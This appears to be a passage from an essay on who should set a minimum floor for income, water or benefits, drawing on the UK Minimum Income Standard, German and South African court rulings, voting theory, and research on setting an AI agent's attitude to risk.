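The evidence for the higher floor is weaker than the evidence about speech. It comes from 31 groups, and the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about −$600 to $7,800. The clearest effect on the floor in the table is the $3,578 increase with a liberal majority under unanimity. Under majority voting the increase is only $87, but the gap of about $3,500 has a standard error of $3,200, so it may be due to chance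 rather than the voting rule.

Women may also have raised the floor through their votes, without changing anybody's mind. Either way, a planner who takes a floor from a few discussion groups should expect it to depend on who took part. The planner could limit this by using many groups with different mixes of people, and could publish the whole range of their answers, since an average of $27,074 doesn't show that some groups chose nothing and others chose $50,000.

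### A minimum that the public agrees item by item

The students had to name a sum in the abstract. Participants in the UK's Minimum Income Standard build one up from particular goods and services. Researchers at Loughborough University have run the project since 2008, with support from an anti-poverty charity, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation. They ask what people need for an acceptable standard of living, which includes taking part in society as well as food, clothes and shelter. Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) explains how a budget takes shape:

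1. Six to eight people from one type of household, such as parents or pensioners, imagine a typical person like themselves and walk through that person's home in their minds. They list what the person needs, how good it should be, how long it will last and where to buy it.
2. Experts check parts of the list. A nutritionist, for example, turns the group's meals into a weekly menu that meets healthy-eating guidelines.
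3. Fresh groups go through the list and amend it. If a group can't settle an item, later groups help to decide.
4. The researchers price everything and work out the income a household needs to pay for it.

New groups start from scratch every four years, most recently in 2024. Two years later, review groups look at the existing lists, and in the other years the researchers only adjust for inflation. The 2026 review involved 13 groups of seven to nine people, or about a hundred people.

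Participants in the discussions can correct each other's ignorance, which a survey can't do. In Bristol, one man called hair braiding a luxury. A woman with children of mixed heritage told him that her children needed it, and the budget includes monthly hairdressing that covers braiding. In Norwich, a woman described feeling left out when her friends discussed a television series she couldn't watch. Groups of working-age adults without children added a streaming service with adverts, at £5.99 a month.

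The largest change in 2026 came from a new assumption about rents rather than from higher expectations. Earlier groups had said that pensioners and families with children could live in social housing, which is cheaper than private renting. The new groups still thought social housing was good enough, but no longer believed people could get it within a reasonable time. They therefore assumed private rents for everyone, which raised the earnings a lone parent with two children needs from £59,800 to £67,600. A government could lower this floor again by building houses, without anybody's living standard falling below what the public thinks acceptable.

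### How the agreed minimum compares with benefits, wages and the poverty line

The table gives the 2026 figures for four households. Where there are children, one is of pre-school age and one is of primary-school age. The weekly budget includes rent and childcare. The last two columns show the share of the required income, after housing and childcare costs, that a household gets from benefits alone and from full-time work at the National Living Wage. That wage is the legal minimum for workers aged 21 and over, and is £12.71 an hour.

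| Household | Weekly budget | Gross income needed a year | Reached on benefits | Reached in full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single working-age adult | £483 | £31,500 | 24% | 73% |
| Lone parent, two children | £1,138 | £67,600 | 36% | 67% |
| Couple, two children | £1,310 | £77,400 | 28% | 80% |
| Pensioner couple | £613 | £33,400 | 83% | – |

British governments evidently apply a much lower floor to people out of work than the public groups do, but their floor for pensioners is much closer to the groups' standard. The figures assume that people claim everything they are entitled to, so some households will have less.

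The Minimum Income Standard is also well above the official poverty line of 60% of median income, and almost every household below that line is below the standard too. The Independent's *Over 4 million working households now struggling to afford a decent life* reports that 25.3 million people were below the standard in 2023/24, up from 16.5 million in 2008/09. About 14.2 million people were in poverty that year, according to the foundation's figures in Mediafax's *Numărul persoanelor aflate în „sărăcie extremă” a atins cel mai ridicat nivel*. Around 11 million people were therefore above the poverty line but below the level the groups considered acceptable. Just over a fifth of people were below the official line and nearly two fifths were below the public's standard, so a planner with an α of 25% would find the country acceptable by the official line and unacceptable by the public's standard.

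The Joseph Rowntree Foundation doesn't present the standard as a poverty threshold, because researchers asked the groups about an acceptable minimum, not about poverty. The budgets include a week's holiday in the UK and regular meals out. Someone who thinks a floor should cover only basic needs could agree with the groups about the acceptable minimum and still set a lower floor.

Even organisations that use the research have adopted less than the full amount. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says in *Updated LWF methodology shows we need to go further and faster* (2026) that workers now need £18.30 an hour to reach the standard. The Living Wage Foundation, which accredits employers who volunteer to pay more than the legal minimum, asks them to pay £14.10 an hour.

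### How far the agreement goes

The evidence suggests that most people, in several countries and over several decades, want some kind of income floor, but not that they agree on its level. In the experiments, the sums that groups had to name varied widely around the average, and they shifted with the country and perhaps with the mix of people. The British groups do converge on a detailed budget, but partly because the method favours agreement. In a review, an item stays on the list unless the group gives a clear reason for changing it and everyone agrees. The 2026 groups left the 2024 clothing list unchanged, which is therefore only modest evidence that they would have written the same list themselves. The years in which groups start from scratch are a better test.

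Under both methods, people choose a floor without seeing what it would cost. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students knew that a floor might lower the average, but they chose it before seeing the incomes available, so they couldn't know by how much. The British groups decide what a household needs without deciding who should pay for it. If the same participants were asked to raise taxes by enough to bring 25 million people up to the standard, they might shorten their list of needs or keep it as it is. A planner could find out by showing groups the floor's shadow price and letting them revise their answers.

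All these floors are also amounts of money. A planner who wants a floor for wellbeing can't convert $12,000 or £31,500 into a level on a scale from 0 to 10, since people on the same income lead different lives. When Cooper and colleagues asked people to choose between levels of life satisfaction, no level stood out as a threshold, so the popularity of income floors may not extend to wellbeing floors. The experiments also don't help with choosing α, because every floor on offer was guaranteed for the whole group. Nobody could accept a 2% risk of falling below it in return for a higher average.

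These studies largely left out the people with most to lose from a low floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer recruited students from university classes, and even the more varied American groups included only people who could spend two hours on a computer task and a discussion. The Minimum Income Standard draws on people from a wider range of backgrounds, but its budgets assume reasonably good health. In Cardiff, a father told his group that his family faced at least an eight-year wait for social housing, even though his son is disabled. Groups like his switched the whole standard to using private rents, but it still leaves out any extra costs of his son's disability.

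## Who should have the authority to set the floor?

Members of the public give widely different answers when researchers ask them where to set the floor, so somebody still has to pick a figure and make it binding. That could be the body that runs the policy, a panel of experts, the legislature, a court, the people at risk, or each individual for themselves. Ideally, whoever decides would know what life is like at each level and what it costs to guarantee, would suffer if the floor was too low, would gain nothing from a wrong answer, and would have to answer for mistakes, but none of these candidates fully meets all of those conditions.

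| Who decides | Knowledge | Exposure to the harm | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body that runs the policy | best on costs and results | usually none | strong, since a low floor is easier to meet | to whoever funds it |
| Experts | good on effects, no better than others on what is acceptable | usually little | depends on who pays them | weak |
| Legislature | broad but shallow | usually little | has to pay for the floor and win elections | elections |
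| Courts | mostly limited to the case before them | usually little | weak | published reasons and appeals |
| People at risk | first-hand | full | they gain from a floor that others pay for | none to those who pay |
| Each individual | good on their own life, often poor on the risk | full | none if nobody else is affected | to themselves |

### The body that runs the policy

The body that runs a policy often sets the floor by default, because it has the data and nobody else has named a figure. In 2004 the City of Johannesburg began a project in Phiri, a township in Soweto, to reduce water losses and unpaid bills. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa (2009), the city re-laid the pipes and installed prepaid meters, which charged households for any water above a free 6 kilolitres a month.

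The city was well placed to know how much water leaked away and what a larger allowance would cost. But it couldn't charge for the free water, so it had a reason to choose a low allowance and call it enough. The physicists who assessed the safety of the Brookhaven collider had a similar conflict of interest, since they were judging an experiment in their own field. A sensible compromise is to require the body that runs a policy to publish the cost of each possible floor, and to let somebody who wouldn't save money from a low floor choose between them.

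AI developers are in the same position as the city. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter writes its own criteria for when a large-scale risk from its model is acceptable, justifies them, and sends them to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the underlying duties with fines, so officials can challenge lenient criteria.

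### Experts

Doctors, nutritionists and economists can estimate what happens to people at each level of income or health, but they have no special insight into how bad a life must be before it is unacceptable. Their calculations often depend on an answer to that question.

Germany pays a single adult on basic benefits €563 a month, not counting rent and heating. *Grundsicherung: Fast 437 Euro fehlen im Monat*, an article on the German advice site Gegen-Hartz, describes a rival calculation that Lutz Hausstein published in September 2026. He priced a basket of goods for a healthy adult living alone at €999.70. He included alcohol and tobacco, which the official calculation leaves out, and didn't assume that people buy second-hand or wait for special offers. A stripped-down basket, with nothing for clothes, furniture or appliances, came to €659.02.

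The smaller basket is useful evidence that €563 is low, because even someone who thinks Hausstein too generous would agree that people need clothes. But no price survey can determine whether a person on benefits should be able to afford a beer. Mollie Orshansky had the same problem when she had to choose between two official food plans for the American poverty line.

When Britain sets its minimum wage, ministers make the value judgement by choosing a target, such as two thirds of median hourly earnings. A commission of employers, trade unionists and independent experts then recommends the rate it estimates will meet that target. Leaving the whole decision to experts makes more sense for something like a pesticide limit, where most people can't judge the danger and few would object to a very cautious figure.

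### A parliament sets the amount and a court checks the calculation

Legislators can weigh a floor against everything else the government pays for, and voters can remove those who choose badly. But people below the floor are usually a small minority, while most voters pay the taxes that fund it. A legislature may therefore set a low floor without losing many votes.

Germany's constitution gives people below the floor some protection from this. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* concerned monthly benefits of €345 for a single adult, €311 for each adult in a couple and €207 for a child under 14. The court held that human dignity and the welfare state principle together give everyone a right to a subsistence minimum, which covers food, clothing, housing, heating, health and some participation in social, cultural and political life.

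The court left the amount to parliament because it depends on what society thinks a dignified life requires and greatly affects public budgets. Judges can reject an amount itself only if it is evidently too low, and the court didn't think the amounts in this case were. Parliament has less discretion over the amount for physical needs than over the amount for social participation. In effect, the court enforces a low floor fairly strictly and lets parliament decide how far above it to go.

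The court examined the calculation much more strictly. Parliament had based the adult rate on what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, leaving out those who lived mainly on social assistance. The court accepted this method and didn't think it had to decide whether another income group would have been better. It noted that including people on assistance would have been circular, since their spending depends on the benefit. But it objected to several later steps in the calculation.

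| Step in the calculation | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Deductions for furs, tailor-made clothes, sports boats and gliders | nobody had checked whether poor households bought any |
| A 15% deduction from spending on electricity | nothing supported that percentage |
| No allowance for education | parliament gave no valid reason |
| Yearly increases in line with pensions | the pension formula doesn't track what people need |
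| 60% of the adult rate for every child under 14 | nobody had studied what children need |

A flat rate can look plausible and still be too low for some children. When the government later analysed family spending, it estimated that children under 6 needed about €191 a month and children aged 6 to 13 about €240. By those estimates, the flat rate of €207 gave younger children €16 more than they needed and left older children €33 short.

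The court also ordered that people with unusual recurring needs, which a flat rate doesn't cover, must be able to claim extra help from the day of the ruling, without waiting for parliament to act. One example from earlier cases was a divorced parent who had to travel a long way to see their children.

For everything else, parliament had until the end of 2010 to produce a proper calculation. It then raised the single adult's rate by only €5, from €359 to €364, and added a package of school and leisure benefits for children. ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010* reports that the court upheld the revised approach in 2014. Checking the calculation can therefore expose careless work, and it seems to have helped children in particular, but a parliament can still choose a low figure and justify it well. The court even accepted that the €345 had appeared in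 a draft law before the detailed calculation was ready, because it held that the order didn't matter if reliable data supported the result.

Court review is also slow. The benefits in the 2010 case had been in force for five years, and the court didn't require parliament to pay arrears.

Later events show how much discretion remains. *Grundsicherung: EM-Rentner klagte auf 200 Euro mehr im Monat*, also from Gegen-Hartz, reports that the Federal Social Court saw no obvious shortfall in the rates for 2022 to 2024 and upheld them against a man who wanted another €200 a month for higher prices. In November 2026 parliament's budget committee recommended keeping the rate at €563 until the end of June 2028. According to *Grundsicherung: Aus steigenden Preisen werden immer neue Nullrunden*, the freeze would apply even if a new survey of spending showed that people needed more. *Grundsicherung: Statt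 Nullrunde Kürzung der Regelsätze* mentions press reports that the new figure could be €5 to €7 lower, so claimants might gain from the freeze at first. Either way, the amount would depend on the budget rather than the survey for more than a year.

### When people may fall below the minimum

A legislature can also weaken a floor by making exceptions to it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019) arose from the case of a trained warehouse clerk who lost 30% of his standard benefit after turning down a warehouse job because he wanted to work in sales. When he later didn't use a voucher for a trial in a sales job, the job centre raised the cut to 60%. The law required a 30% cut for the first breach, 60% for the second and the loss of all benefits for further breaches, each for a fixed three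 months.

The court accepted that parliament could make benefits depend on reasonable cooperation. It allowed the 30% cut on condition that officials could waive it for extreme hardship and end it once the person cooperated. It rejected the larger cuts because there was no compelling evidence that they worked. The government had been imposing sanctions for years, and the court held that the longer such rules have been in force, the less parliament may rely on assumptions about their effects.

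That is a good general rule for exceptions to a floor. A parliament can try something whose results it can't yet predict, but it has to find out what happened to the people affected. The ruling also shows that the German minimum isn't absolute. At the current rate, a 30% cut of €168.90 leaves €394.10, well below the sum parliament considers necessary.

The court allowed a total cut only for someone who refuses a reasonable job that is really available and would pay enough to live on, because that person could reach the minimum by taking the job. Parliament used a similar formula in a reform passed on 5 March 2026, according to the labour ministry's *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (BMAS, 2026). People who wilfully refuse an available job can lose the whole standard benefit for up to two months, according to a leaflet from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal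 employment agency.

The reform also allows officials to withdraw the standard benefit after missed appointments. This is harder to defend on the same grounds, since keeping an appointment provides no income. The evidence for tougher sanctions isn't strong either. The IAB, the agency's own research institute, considers it quite possible that they will be more effective, but doesn't rule out that people will take worse jobs or stop looking for work.

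The court can examine the reform only if someone entitled to bring a case does so. *Neue Grundsicherung unter Verfassungsverdacht*, another Gegen-Hartz article, explains that a quarter of the members of parliament, or 158 people, can ask for a review. The Greens and the Left, the two opposition parties to the left of the government, have only 149 between them. The federal government or a state government can also apply, and a social court can refer a case. People who have lost money have the strongest reason to challenge the law, but they are likely to have the hardest route because they have to go through the lower courts first.

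### Courts that name a figure

Two South African courts set the figure themselves, which the German court had refused to do. Five residents of Phiri challenged Johannesburg's water allowance under the constitutional right to "sufficient water". IOL's *Prepaid water meters are unconstitutional* reports that the High Court ordered the city to supply 50 litres per person a day. On appeal, the Supreme Court of Appeal defined sufficient water as the quantity required for a dignified human existence, and put it at 42 litres (*City of Johannesburg v L Mazibuko*, 2009).

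The city's 6 kilolitres a month comes to 200 litres a day for the whole household, so whether that is enough depends on how many people share it.

| Who decided | Free water per person a day | Largest household for which 6 kilolitres a month is enough |
|---|---|---|
| City of Johannesburg | 25 litres, in a household of eight | 8 people |
| High Court | 50 litres | 4 people |
| Supreme Court of Appeal | 42 litres | 4 people |
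| Constitutional Court | no figure | – |

The two lower courts' figures would have led to different costs, but the same households had too little water under either one. The city had set one allowance for every household regardless of size, so each person got 50 litres in a household of four but only 40 in a household of five. Household size therefore mattered more than the exact floor. SACSIS's *Constitutional Water Rights Judgment Gets It Wrong* (2009) objects to the uniform allowance, pointing to the many poor households in Phiri with several dwellings on one plot.

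In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009), the Constitutional Court of South Africa declined to name a required quantity of water and held that the city's policy was reasonable. Justice Kate O'Regan thought the government was better placed than a court to investigate social conditions and decide what it could afford, and that a fixed quantity might be too rigid. The city had revised its policy several times during the case, which she took as a sign that litigation can make officials explain and improve their decisions even if the residents lose.

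The court had taken a similar approach to housing in 2000, in a case brought by Irene Grootboom and several hundred others who were living on a sports field after the authorities evicted them from private land. A lower court had ordered shelter for the children and their parents, and had suggested tents, latrines and water as the bare minimum. The Constitutional Court declined to define a minimum. It thought people's needs differed too much, since some lacked only land while others needed a house or financial help, and that it didn't have the information to choose. It held instead that the state's housing programme was unreasonable because it offered nothing to people in desperate need. The ruling was an important victory, but it gave nobody a right to a house by a particular date, and Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

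Lawyers in both cases wanted the court to adopt the idea of a minimum core. The idea comes from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a group of 18 independent experts that monitors an international treaty. In 1990 the committee concluded that every state must ensure at least minimum essential levels of each right in the treaty. If "any significant number" of people lack essential food, basic health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the committee presumes that the state is breaking the treaty. The state can blame a lack of resources only if it shows that it has made every effort to meet these needs first.

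The main practical difference is the burden of proof. In South Africa, residents who want more water have to persuade a court that the city's policy is unreasonable. With a minimum core, they would only have to show that they lack the minimum, and the government would have to justify the shortfall. A minimum core therefore favours the people below the floor, who rarely have access to the government's accounts.

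But the doctrine doesn't provide the numbers either. The committee's 1990 statement doesn't define basic shelter, and its phrase "significant number" implies a tolerated risk, α, without stating it. Somebody has to set both for each country, and the committee can't enforce its own view. In 2000 the committee also declared that states could never justify failing to meet the core obligations on health, so a very poor country that can't meet the floor is permanently in violation.

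The South African cases give some support to both sides. The Phiri residents needed a figure, because the city could call almost any allowance reasonable. But the judges heard evidence about one township and had to decide a question affecting water budgets across the country. A court could avoid much of this difficulty by rejecting an allowance as too low without naming the right one, or by setting a temporary one until the government produced its own. The appeal court set a temporary allowance of 42 litres, which, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*, applied only to registered poor households while the city rewrote its policy.

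### Giving the decision to the people at risk

The people who might fall below a floor suffer if it is too low, and they know things that outsiders miss. For example, a mother in Bristol explained to a public budget group why her children needed hair braiding. A moral argument from consent also supports giving these people authority, because those who would bear a 2% risk of disaster have a stronger claim to decide whether to accept it than a planner who bears none of it.

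But other people usually have to give something up to provide the floor. If Ann can set her own guaranteed minimum and Bob has to provide it, she has little reason to stop at what she needs. Deprivation can also make people ask for too little, as with the contented woman whose family never let her go to school. Both problems give outsiders a reason to check what people at risk want against other evidence, but not to ignore it.

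It may also be hard to say who is at risk. In the earlier example of the undetected allergy, everyone is at risk until a test identifies the ten allergic people, who are then a tiny minority of the voters. If a policy will mostly harm people who aren't yet born, most of the people at risk can't take part.

### Voting on a number

Suppose five people vote on a floor between 0 and 10. Ann and Bob are likely to fall below it, and the other three are not. Ann wants 7, Bob 6, Carl 4, Dana 3 and Eve 2. Each person likes a floor less the further it is above or below their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

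If the group takes the average, the floor is 4.4. Ann can raise it to 5 by claiming she wants 10, and Eve has a similar reason to claim she wants 0. If the group takes the median, the floor is 4, and neither can gain by lying. Ann's vote is already above the middle, so raising it changes nothing, while a vote below 4 would only lower the floor. The reverse is true for Eve.

The median also doesn't reflect how much people have at stake. Suppose that raising the floor from 4 to 6 would improve Ann's and Bob's lives by 2 points each and cost the others half a point each. The group would gain 2.5 points overall, but three of the five would still vote for 4 or less. Even if Ann became desperate and wanted a floor of 10, the result would stay at 4. As long as Carl, Dana and Eve want figures between 2 and 4, the median will be in that range, whatever Ann and Bob want.

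One remedy is to give Ann and Bob a veto, so that either can reject the group's figure and keep the existing floor. If the existing floor is 6, they can block a cut to 4. If it is 1, the veto doesn't help much, because they would both rather have 4. The veto also brings back the incentive to bluff, since Ann might get more than 4 by threatening to reject it. If Eve has a veto too, she can block a rise from 1 to 4, assuming she prefers the figure closer to 2. Vetoes therefore work best for protecting a good floor that already exists.

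Another remedy is to give Ann and Bob two votes each. The seven votes are then 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the median is 6. Nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite figure, but Ann and Bob now have a majority, so they can outvote the people who pay. In a country where 2% of people were at risk, each person at risk would need more than 49 votes for the group to have a majority. People would also have a strong reason to claim falsely that they were at risk.

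Reserved seats are less drastic. Suppose a committee of five comfortable people would vote for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, giving a median of 3. If Ann and Bob replace the two who wanted 4, the votes are 2, 3, 3, 6 and 7, and the median is still 3. Replacing the member who wanted 2 and one who wanted 3 would raise it only to 4. Ann and Bob can explain what life near the floor is like, which may change some votes, but the other three can ignore them. In the experiments on group discussion, women in a small minority spoke more when the group needed a unanimous vote, so a reserved seat probably helps more if the committee can't decide without that member's agreement.

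In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed which alternatives to the plain median give voters no reason to lie. If people report only their favourite figure and all votes count equally, every such rule amounts to adding some fixed ballots to the real ones and taking the median of them all. With two fixed ballots at 10, the five voters choose 6. With two at 5, they choose 5, and four of the five would have to agree to move the floor in either direction. A constitution could use fixed ballots to protect a minority without deciding who belongs to it. But whoever writes the constitution has to place those ballots, which is very close to choosing the floor.

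Voting is even harder when the group must also choose α. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, policy A puts everyone at 6, while policy B puts 950 people at 8 and 50 at 3.

| Voter | Floor | Tolerated risk | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0% | B |
| Second | 5 | 5% | B |
| Third | 5 | 0% | A |
| Median of each column | 5 | 0% | A |

Two of the three voters want numbers that lead to policy B, but voting on each number separately leads to policy A. The group could avoid this by voting on the policies themselves, but it would then have no general rule for the next decision.

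### Each person for themselves

People could also choose their own floors. This works well when one person's choice barely affects anyone else. A patient deciding between steady medication and a risky operation can decide what chance of death she will accept, and her doctor doesn't need a figure that suits everybody. The doctor still has to explain the risks, because patients may misjudge small probabilities.

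Letting each person set their own floor doesn't work for a policy that everyone shares. If all five voters have a right to their own floor and the government can choose only one, it has to satisfy Ann, who wants the highest, 7. In the example of 1,000 people, none of the available policies can guarantee a floor of 7. A free choice may also reflect a lack of alternatives, as with the miner who takes a dangerous job.

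The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a planner choosing for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable (discussed in Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*). This rule avoids giving the most fearful person control of the policy, but somebody has to decide which attitudes are reasonable, and a planner could use that discretion to get the policy they prefer.

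Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote three papers for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, on whether users or developers should set the attitude to risk of an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision). They describe two models. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, which suits an assistant that sends emails in the user's name. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits. The second model may be better for a user who always picks the safest investment and ends up with much less to retire on. It also suits self-driving cars, which shouldn't copy a reckless driver. The choice depends partly on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. If an adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, the client has lost something only if she cares about avoiding such risks as well as about money. Developers have an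 interest in the answer, because a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation. One developer, OpenAI, provided funding for the papers. A developer's limits are easier to justify when they protect other people than when they override a risk that only the user would bear.
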